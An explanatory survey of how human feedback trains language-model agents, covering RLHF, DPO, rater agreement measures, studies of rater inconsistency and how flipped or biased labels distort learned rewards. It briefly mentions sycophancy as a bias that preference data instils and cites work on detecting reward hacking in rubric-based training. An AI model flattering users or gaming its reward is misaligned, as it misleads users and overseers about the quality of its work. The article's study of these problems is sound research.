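# Training language-model agents with feedback from non-expert teachers: how reliable it is and what the model learns

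## How human feedback trains a language-model agent

A language model is a program that produces text, and developers shape what it produces partly by training it on people's judgments. A language-model agent uses such a model to work through a task in steps, calling tools, browsing or editing files until the task is finished. For example, a user might ask a shopping agent for waterproof walking boots in size 42, for under 120 euros, by Friday. The model writes a search query, reads the results, opens some listings, puts a pair in the basket and then either orders them or checks with the user first. The model writes each of these actions as text, so methods that developers first used on chat assistants can also train agents.

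A teacher is anyone whose feedback is used in training. The teacher looks at an attempt, such as an order for boots and the clicks that led to it, and records a judgment. Software converts the judgment into a quantity that training can raise or lower. An optimization algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that attempts like the approved one become more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, which means a rule for choosing the next output or action. Because the same weights also handle requests for toasters and train tickets, a judgment about boots can change how the agent handles those requests too.

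### Forms of feedback

| Form | In the shopping example | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The teacher sees two runs and prefers the first | An order between two runs, with no sign of whether either was good |
| Rating | The teacher gives the run 4 out of 5 | A place on a scale that another teacher may use differently |
| Yes or no | The teacher clicks thumbs down | One bit about one run, without a reason |
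| Written correction | The teacher writes that the boots are water-resistant, not waterproof | The location of the fault, and often the remedy |
| Implicit feedback | The user sends the boots back | A trace of ordinary behaviour, which may have nothing to do with the agent |

A single score looks like the most convenient of these formats, but Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues warn in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback for text generation, that reducing a complicated output to one number can be hard and ill-defined, and that scores may not separate outputs of similar quality. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than scores. On simulated robot tasks, the agent also learned better from comparisons than from scores, even when a simulated teacher supplied the exact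 score of each clip, probably because the scores varied so much in scale that they were hard to predict. On Atari video games, neither format was consistently better.

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture on current practice, Lambert says that almost everyone reduces a comparison of two answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, even when the interface recorded how much better one answer was. A slight preference and an overwhelming one therefore get the same label.

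*Bridging the Gap* treats written feedback as the format that can name specific shortcomings. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that learned rewards were much less robust when they came from an expert's scores alone than when they came from the expert's full comments. The "expert" was a strong language model standing in for a person, so the result is evidence about the format but doesn't show how well people write such comments. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the teacher. For example, Kreutzer and colleagues (2018), whose work Fernandes and colleagues describe, proposed deriving a translation model's reward from users' search queries.

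Training an agent also requires deciding how much behaviour to show the teacher at once. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and with very short ones people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of the game Qbert, and the researchers suggested that confusing clips might be the reason. With the shopping agent, the teacher could be shown a single click, which is quick to look at but hard to interpret, or the whole purchase.

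### Three routes from judgment to weights

The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second model on the teacher's feedback and uses that model to train the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters, who are teachers a developer pays to judge outputs, first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Raters then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. Each pair of outputs in a ranking gives one preference label, a record that the teacher judged one output better than the other, so a ranking of nine gives 36 labels. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output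 and returns one number for how good the output is.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those numbers to the labels. It gives the probability that a teacher prefers attempt A to attempt B as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a run that found waterproof boots for 95 euros and 0.5 to a run that bought a water-resistant pair for 80. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the prediction is that teachers will prefer the first run 82 times in 100. Training then makes the labels that actually came in as probable as possible, by reducing a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave them. If the teacher prefers the first run, the loss is about 0.20 and little changes.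 If the teacher picks the cheaper pair, the loss is about 1.70, and the push on the gap between the two rewards is four and a half times as strong. The push is the same whether the teacher noticed something real or misread the listing. Christiano and colleagues made an allowance for slips by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the difference.

This formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every prediction unchanged, so the reward ranks attempts but doesn't set a threshold between bad and good ones.

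In the last stage, the policy attempts new requests, the reward model scores the attempts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. No teacher looks at these attempts. Because the reward model is accurate only for the kind of output it was trained on, training includes a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model. A constant, β, sets the penalty's weight.

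Assigning credit was easy for InstructGPT because the model gave one answer to each prompt and received one reward for it. A shopping agent looking for boots may take thirty actions before anyone can judge its choice, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which actions helped. Christiano and colleagues trained agents that also acted in steps. They had the reward model score every step and added up the scores over a clip, so a comparison between two clips could still divide credit among individual actions.

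The second route removes the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective, reward minus β times the drift from a reference model. The policy that maximizes it has an exact formula: take the reference model's probability for each output $y$ to a prompt $x$, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives

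$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where π is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would be very expensive. But it is the same for both outputs in a pair, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing except the policy, the reference model and the labels:

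$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_A - \Delta_B)\big), \qquad \Delta_y = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here A is the preferred output and B the rejected one, and Δ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable an output is under the policy than under the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) lowers this loss by making the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Its updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. If β is 0.1, the 82% prediction for the boots requires the odds between the two runs to shift by a factor of about 3.3 million, which is roughly 1% per word over a run of a thousand words.

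Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It did as well as RLHF or better, and it is far simpler to run. None of those tasks involved tools or long chains of action. Standard DPO also learns from a fixed set of labels, and earlier work suggests this can be a problem. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. Their setup used a separate reward model, which DPO does not have, so the finding applies to DPO only by analogy.

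The third and simplest route is to discard the attempts that teachers rejected and fine-tune the model to reproduce the accepted ones, just as it would learn from human examples. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 this way, on human demonstrations and the model outputs with the highest ratings, according to Fernandes and colleagues. They note that the rejected attempts may hold useful information that never reaches the learner. For example, the model learns nothing from a run that bought the wrong boots. It is also trained on every step of an accepted run, including any pointless detour before a good purchase.

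### Who the teachers are, and what they may not know

Some teachers are crowd workers, who pick up small tasks on an online platform. Others are contractors, who stay with a project and follow its written instructions. Specialists do narrower jobs; professional translators, for example, mark the errors in machine translations. End users also teach when they click thumbs up or down, choose between two answers or report a fault. Anthropic lists user feedback and bug reports among the data it may train on.

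For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, it assigned most comparisons to a single contractor, although two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, so Ouyang and colleagues say that the model also learned the researchers' preferences. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

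A non-expert teacher may lack knowledge of the task, of machine learning, or of both. For example, an engineer who trains reward models may not know whether a membrane keeps water out of boots better than a coating, what decent boots cost, or how to recognize a fake shop. A mountain guide may know all of this but have no idea what the training will do with a click. Many paid raters lack both kinds of knowledge. Results about teachers who lack one kind are poor evidence about teachers who lack the other.

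Early research mostly studied trainers who did not know machine learning. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, argued that pressing a key for "good" or "bad" requires less expertise than giving advice or demonstrating the task, since the trainer only has to recognize good behaviour. Their agent learned to predict the trainer's approval and chose the action with the highest predicted approval. It did not plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered the consequences. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had nine people train agents to play Tetris and nineteen train a simulated car to rock its way up a hill. At least a quarter of each group could not program. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game, compared with five or none for earlier methods, though the best automatic methods cleared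 hundreds of thousands after thousands of games.

On the car task, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better. Four people is a very small sample, but the result goes against what some insiders expected. *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone) reproduces an e-mail that offered the AI students in the Tetris experiment a prize for the best agent and joked that competitors from outside the field "probably can't put up a fight". The result is not general, however. *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* (Taylor, Nissen and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which non-roboticists and roboticists taught a robot in significantly different ways, which affected how well some algorithms performed. It also lists the effect of a teacher's skill at the task itself as an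 open question.

In these games, anyone could see what counted as success. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended this to a bowling game, in which all nine agents matched or beat their own trainers' average score after 15 minutes of training. People can evidently teach an agent to do some things better than they can themselves, provided they can see the score.

In the same year, Christiano and colleagues reduced the human effort this kind of teaching required enough to make it practical for large neural networks. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. On simulated robots, about 700 comparisons were enough to train an agent that performed nearly as well as one with access to the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The researchers themselves made the 900 comparisons behind the best-known result, a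 one-legged robot that does backflips, so it is weaker evidence about non-expert teachers than it seems.

InstructGPT applied the method to general text instructions. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. Both findings measure how well the model pleased raters much like its teachers.

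### Human feedback beside automatic checks and AI judges

People are now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and coding, developers rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs a test. For the shopping agent, a program can check the size, price and delivery date, but not whether the boots suited the user or whether the agent should have asked before it paid. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute a growing reliance on human feedback to the lack of dependable checkers for many realistic tasks.

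*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes human preference data as expensive and as a source of biases such as sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. The usual substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model judges outputs in place of a human rater. If the judging model has learned to imitate raters, it may inherit their biases. A newer variant has the judging model apply a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and combines the results into one reward. This extends automatic scoring to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that it also makes training depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

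When AI judges do the scoring, people often check the judges' work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human feedback throughout training infeasible. Instead, two of its researchers scored outputs from 24 evaluation steps by hand, and their scores differed from the automatic judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the judge's own rubric, so the result shows that the judge applied the criteria much as they did, but not whether ordinary users would have chosen those criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, compared human-revised rubrics with model-written ones on 200 training examples. Both gave broadly the same pattern of scores, but the human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, mostly because people had tightened criteria that were too permissive or too vague.

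## Measuring whether teachers are consistent

Researchers who check an automatic judge against their own scores treat human judgment as the standard. Its value as a standard depends partly on its consistency, which researchers measure in three ways.

Suppose two raters compare two runs of the shopping agent and both prefer the one that bought the 95-euro boots. The raters show agreement with other teachers. If a mountain guide whom the developer trusts picks the same run, they also agree with a reference judgment, which is an answer that someone has decided to treat as correct. If one rater sees the two runs again a week later and makes the same choice, that rater shows self-consistency. Teachers can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, two raters who both think "water-resistant" means "waterproof" will agree with each other and repeat their own choices while making the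 same mistake every time.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who choose by tossing coins agree half the time, so raw agreement makes raters look better than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

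InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each rater picks the first answer in half of all cases, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46, which means the raters' agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect.

With two more assumptions, the same figure gives an estimate of accuracy. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability $a$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

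$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73$$

and $a$ is about 0.84, if raters do better than chance. Independence does most of the work here. When two raters split on a two-way choice, exactly one of them is right, so the 27% of disagreements add 13.5 points to their average accuracy. The other 73% could be all right or all wrong. Without independence, average accuracy could therefore lie anywhere between 13.5% and 86.5%.

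Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all answers are the same. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, one person accepted all 200 items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. The two people had almost no opportunity to show that they could tell good items from bad, so the zero doesn't mean they judged badly.

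Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two raters, missing judgments and graded scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between judgments of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between judgments drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts, so the difference between a 4 and a 5 can count far less than the difference between a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa allows similar weighting. In the 73% example, with a large sample, $D_o$ is 0.27 and $D_e$ is 0.5, so alpha is again 0.46.

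*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is unusual in reporting all three kinds of consistency, for people who rated how similar two model outputs were. The raters gave stable scores when they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order. Some pairs consisted of two identical texts, so the correct answer was known, and raters judged 15 of 16 of these correctly in the second round. Although the raters were evidently paying attention and had settled views, they agreed less with each other, with an alpha of only 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

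### Agreement rates in the early datasets

The best-known agreement rates come from 2022. For InstructGPT, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and contractors who had produced none of it agreed about 77% of the time. OpenAI had chosen its contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers. According to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the screening counted against applicants who did so less than 75% of the time.

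In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected the widely used helpful-and-harmless dataset and reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. This figure measures the workers' agreement with researchers, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's workers agreed with each other less than OpenAI's did. Coyne also points out that Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement and that it let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

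In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students re-judge 720 items from Anthropic's data, with two students per item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. When the students compared two answers, both chose the same option 59% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. The 59% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 73%, because the students could also choose "no preference" and, given their mix of answers, would have agreed about 36% of the time by chance.

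The same students also scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. Christiano and colleagues had found comparisons much more consistent than scores, but here the two formats were about equally consistent, with preferences derived from the scores giving a kappa of 0.38. A student favored the same option in both formats only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed within one format, although kappa was somewhat higher, at 0.50. The items students disagreed about most in one format were mostly different from those they disagreed about most in the other. How hard an item is to judge seems to depend heavily on how the researcher asks.

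### Asking the same person again

A pure test of self-consistency asks the same question twice in the same format. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one. People compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal memories and the other without. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

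Lack of expertise can't easily explain these reversals, because people were asked which answer they would rather receive. But the sample is small, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. "About the same" was also an option, so some people who didn't repeat a choice may have become indifferent rather than switched sides. The researchers still considered slight preferences too unstable and tested their models only on strong ones. Developers can't separate strong preferences from slight ones if they have reduced every comparison to "chosen" and "rejected".

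In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the most extensive argument that inconsistency is a serious problem. They want developers to establish whether a judgment records a preference at all before debating how to combine judgments. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same policy question at different times. He called such answers non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention, and from measurement artifacts, such as a rating by someone who misread the model's answer.

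They looked for repeated judgments in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held conversations with 21 language models. They rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

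Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They called a pair of similar items inconsistent if the same rater scored the two at least 15 points apart, which they estimated as roughly one standard deviation of a rater's usual shifts. They found that 19.9% of about 680 PRISM pairs and 35.7% of 673 PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

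Among the PRISM raters, 26.6% had at least one inconsistent pair, as did 91% of the PluriHarms raters. Both figures are higher than the share of pairs that were inconsistent. The 91% is about what would be expected from the rate per pair. Each PluriHarms rater judged almost seven similar pairs, and someone with a 35.7% chance of an inconsistency on each of seven pairs has about a 95% chance of at least one. The PRISM raters in the comparison had fewer than two pairs each on average, so they had less opportunity to contradict themselves. The median PluriHarms rater was inconsistent on 36.7% of pairs, close to the pooled rate, because all the raters contributed about equally to it.

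The pair rates probably overstate how inconsistent raters are. Up to four models answered each opening prompt in PRISM, so two "similar" items can be different answers to the same prompt, and a rater may have had good reason to score them 20 points apart. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. A robustness check in the same paper found 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs inconsistent, perhaps because it included many more pairs with different answers.

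PluriHarms has a similar problem. It contains no repeated prompts, and the 673 judgments come from only seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to see a difference in four of these pairs. For example, one prompt about a school's records asked for more personal details than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, roughly 100 of the 240 inconsistencies were in the direction they expected. After they allowed for differences in content and applied a stricter threshold to the equivalent prompts, 11.6% of the judgments remained inconsistent.

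Some of those differences are hard to justify. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of judgments differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

The PRISM data also contained 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified these by reading them:

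| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

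No plausible taste in greetings produces all three scores in the paper's greeting example, but the other answers on the screen might explain them. Raters saw opening answers side by side, so a plain greeting might earn 50 next to three others like it and 10 next to a much better one. Kirk and colleagues also warn that the slider adds noise to a person's scores. A shift that affected all the answers on a screen equally would not affect a reward model trained on comparisons between them.

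The categories also depend partly on the coding rules. The researchers decided that nobody could plausibly hold a preference about small talk, so all 18 inconsistencies on such content were classified as non-attitudes. They then cite this regularity as evidence against mere inattention, but it is weak evidence because the rules helped create it. They also classified only inconsistent pairs, 57% of which were non-attitudes. As they acknowledge, this figure doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in preference data as a whole.

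PluriHarms also reports an inconsistency ratio, which can be computed without repeated or equivalent items. The ratio divides the spread of a rater's scores within one theme, such as privacy, by the spread of the same rater's scores in random sets of prompts. Raters with a ratio below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Raters' background, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation in the ratio.

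Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive, so giving everyone an equal vote makes the result more lenient. But a higher ratio could also come from careful judgment. A theme can include both mild and serious requests, and a person who judges each request on its merits will spread their scores more widely within a theme than one who reacts to the topic.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the high-ratio raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They do not give the denominator. In the appendix's simulation with random panels of five raters, 17 prompts flipped, which would be 11.3% of the 150 prompts. Keeping only the high-ratio raters flipped 11. Li and colleagues had deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts, on which a small panel's majority flips easily, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary data. Ghafouri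 and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

One defense of current practice is that reward models already allow for inconsistency. Bradley–Terry is a random-utility model, which treats each choice as reflecting an underlying value plus random fluctuation. People should reverse themselves often when two outputs are nearly equal and rarely when one is much better. If all pairs are alike and a person repeats a choice 68% of the time, as in the memory experiment, the model implies about an 80% chance of picking the better answer on each occasion, or a reward gap of 1.4. Random scores for greetings would average out to a gap near zero.

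Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the errors are not random. They depend on wording and task design, so averaging doesn't remove them, although a richer model of noise might represent them. They also argue that where people have no attitude, there is no true preference for averaging to recover. The argument about wording is more convincing. The reactor request that mentioned alarms got an average harm score of 79.6, while the version that didn't got 64.7. More ratings would not close that gap, whether it is an error or a real difference that the researchers overlooked. Non-attitudes may be less harmful, since a reward model that scores two greetings equally is correct if people have no preference between them.

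### Why teachers disagree

Repeat tests can't detect when raters consistently apply different standards. One rater may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and both will pass.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets that had kept every rater's judgment. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them felt more than a slight preference. This covered 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. Weighted kappa was 0.27 and 0.39. The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, and these were the most common:

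| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between raters comes from individual taste and from different readings of the request, not from raters' mistakes. In one pair of answers, the user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer took 356 words and the other 53, and neither length is wrong. In another pair, the user had told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server's strengths in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without asking the raters. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 pairs from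 each dataset, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed a sample of Anthropic's data and found that some labels were plainly wrong. For example, a user who already planned to play board games on a date asked for other activities, and the original rater preferred an answer that went on about board games to one that suggested other things to do. When the reviewers disagreed with each other, the main causes were different thresholds for the same criterion (37%), different criteria (29%) and subjective questions (28%).

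In other pairs, both answers were bad. Both might explain how to cheat in an exam, for example, or both might be false. The original raters had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick one, and the dataset records that pick the same way as a firm preference. Among pairs in which the reviewers agreed both answers were bad, Yeh and colleagues traced 39% of the unreliability to harmful suggestions and 36% to misinformation. Dsouza and Kovatchev offered a "no preference" option on data from the same source, and their students used it for 20% of judgments.

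Reading behaviour may reveal some of this indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two answers before choosing between them. It reports that raters who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, while raters who re-read passages agreed more often. A developer who sees only the final choice can't tell these two kinds of reading apart.

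### What the judgment is for

Whether disagreement counts as a fault depends on why the developer asked. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, they apply the developer's own views to cases that the developer has no time to judge, and the developer can overrule them freely. In the evidence role, they supply information about something that doesn't depend on the developer, either a fact or what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, they help to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it will affect. Each role calls for a different test of reliability:

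| Role | Question about the shopping agent | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Did it follow our rule on asking before it pays? | Agreement with the developer's answers and among raters |
| Evidence about a fact | Are these boots waterproof? | Agreement among raters who know the subject |
| Evidence about preferences | Would most customers be happy with this purchase? | Whether the raters reflect the range of customers |
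| Authority | Should shopping agents be allowed to pay without asking? | Whether the raters are a fair sample of the public |

In the last two rows, low agreement may be an accurate result, and removing dissenters would distort it. The calculation of 84% accuracy from 73% agreement also doesn't apply there, because it requires every pair to have a right answer. Self-consistency is still useful in all four cases, but a person who votes differently after thinking about a question for a week has not necessarily made an error.

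Coyne places Anthropic's early work under evidence and InstructGPT under extension, because InstructGPT's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Developers often leave the role unclear. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne suspects that instructions like this partly explain the low agreement rates in the field. If so, some of the contractors who disagreed about InstructGPT's answers were applying different standards.

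## How feedback errors change the learned reward

Raters can give the same label for different reasons, and the label's effect on the learned reward depends on the reason. A rater who prefers a run in which the agent bought the wrong boots may have clicked the wrong button, may always favour the run with the more confident closing message, or may care more about price than about waterproofing.

### Random flips

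Suppose teachers prefer run A to run B with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(r_A − r_B), and that chance then reverses a share ε of the labels, whatever the runs contain. A label favours A if the teacher preferred A and the label survived, or if the teacher preferred B and the label flipped:

$$P(\text{label favours } A) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(r_A - r_B)\big) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

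*ROPO* (2024) derives the same expression for the preference that DPO learns from flipped labels.

If 80% of error-free labels comparing two runs would favour the one with the waterproof boots, the true reward gap is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. When ε is 0.2, the share of labels favouring that run falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly learns a gap of log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The better run still gets the higher reward, but the gap is only a little over half its true size. The ranking stays correct as long as ε is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels carry no information about which run is better, and above 0.5 the ranking reverses.

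Flipped labels shrink the reward gap most for the clearest preferences. When 20% of labels are flipped, a 99% preference looks like a 79% one, and its gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35. No gap can exceed 1.39, however bad the worse run was. The gap between a good run and one that orders forty pairs of boots is therefore less than twice the gap between a good run and the disappointing one in the 80% example. For an agent that can spend money or delete files, this loss of contrast may matter more than the occasional wrong label.

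Smaller reward gaps also change the policy less. If β, the weight of the penalty on drift, is 0.1, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds between two runs by about a million, and a gap of 0.75 multiplies them by about 1,900. Lowering β can compensate for one pair but not for all of them, because different gaps shrink by different proportions. It is better to include the flip rate ε in the predicted probability. Christiano and colleagues do this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

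Random flips also raise the number of labels needed. The reward model learns from how far a share lies from 50%, and in the example this distance falls from 30 points to 18. The sampling error of a share based on n labels is at most about 0.5/√n. To keep the signal equally clear, n must grow by a factor of (30/18)², or 2.8. In general the factor is 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

| Labels flipped | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
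|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a bound of the same form. They correct the DPO loss so that its average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels, and show that the error in the learned parameters is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

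where d is the number of parameters. Matching the accuracy of clean data therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The proof assumes that the developer knows ε, that the policy has a simple log-linear form and that the starting model's outputs cover the relevant possibilities. For neural networks the bound has a further term that more data does not remove.

Rater agreement can be used to estimate how many extra labels are needed to offset random errors. If two raters err independently with probability ε and each option is right about half the time, Cohen's kappa equals (1 − 2ε)², so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/kappa. InstructGPT's contractors had a kappa of about 0.46, so OpenAI would have needed about 2.2 times as many labels as with error-free raters, provided all the disagreement was random. That is practical when a teacher compares two short answers,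 but less so when the teacher has to follow two thirty-step runs.

Developers don't need to measure the preference on every pair precisely, because a single label is an unbiased estimate of the preference and a network pools what it learns from thousands of similar pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that measuring the preference on a close pair to within 10 points would take between 28 and 97 labels, depending on the confidence required, whereas most datasets have one label per pair.

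Thumbs up and thumbs down follow a similar rule. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, start from a checker that approves a share ρ⁺ of bad attempts and rejects a share ρ⁻ of good ones. The average difference in reward between good and bad attempts then shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

which is 1 − 2ε when both rates equal ε. The algebra is the same if the checker is a person. In one study they describe, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30% flips, so tolerance depends heavily on the model. Wrong approvals also cost more than wrong rejections. In a coding experiment with J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were approvals and 16.0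 when most were rejections, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

### Systematic errors

Now suppose that teachers make no random slips but give a bonus b for a feature f that they happen to like, such as length or a confident tone. The labels then follow

$$P(\text{label favours } A) = \sigma\big((r_A - r_B) + b\,(f_A - f_B)\big)$$

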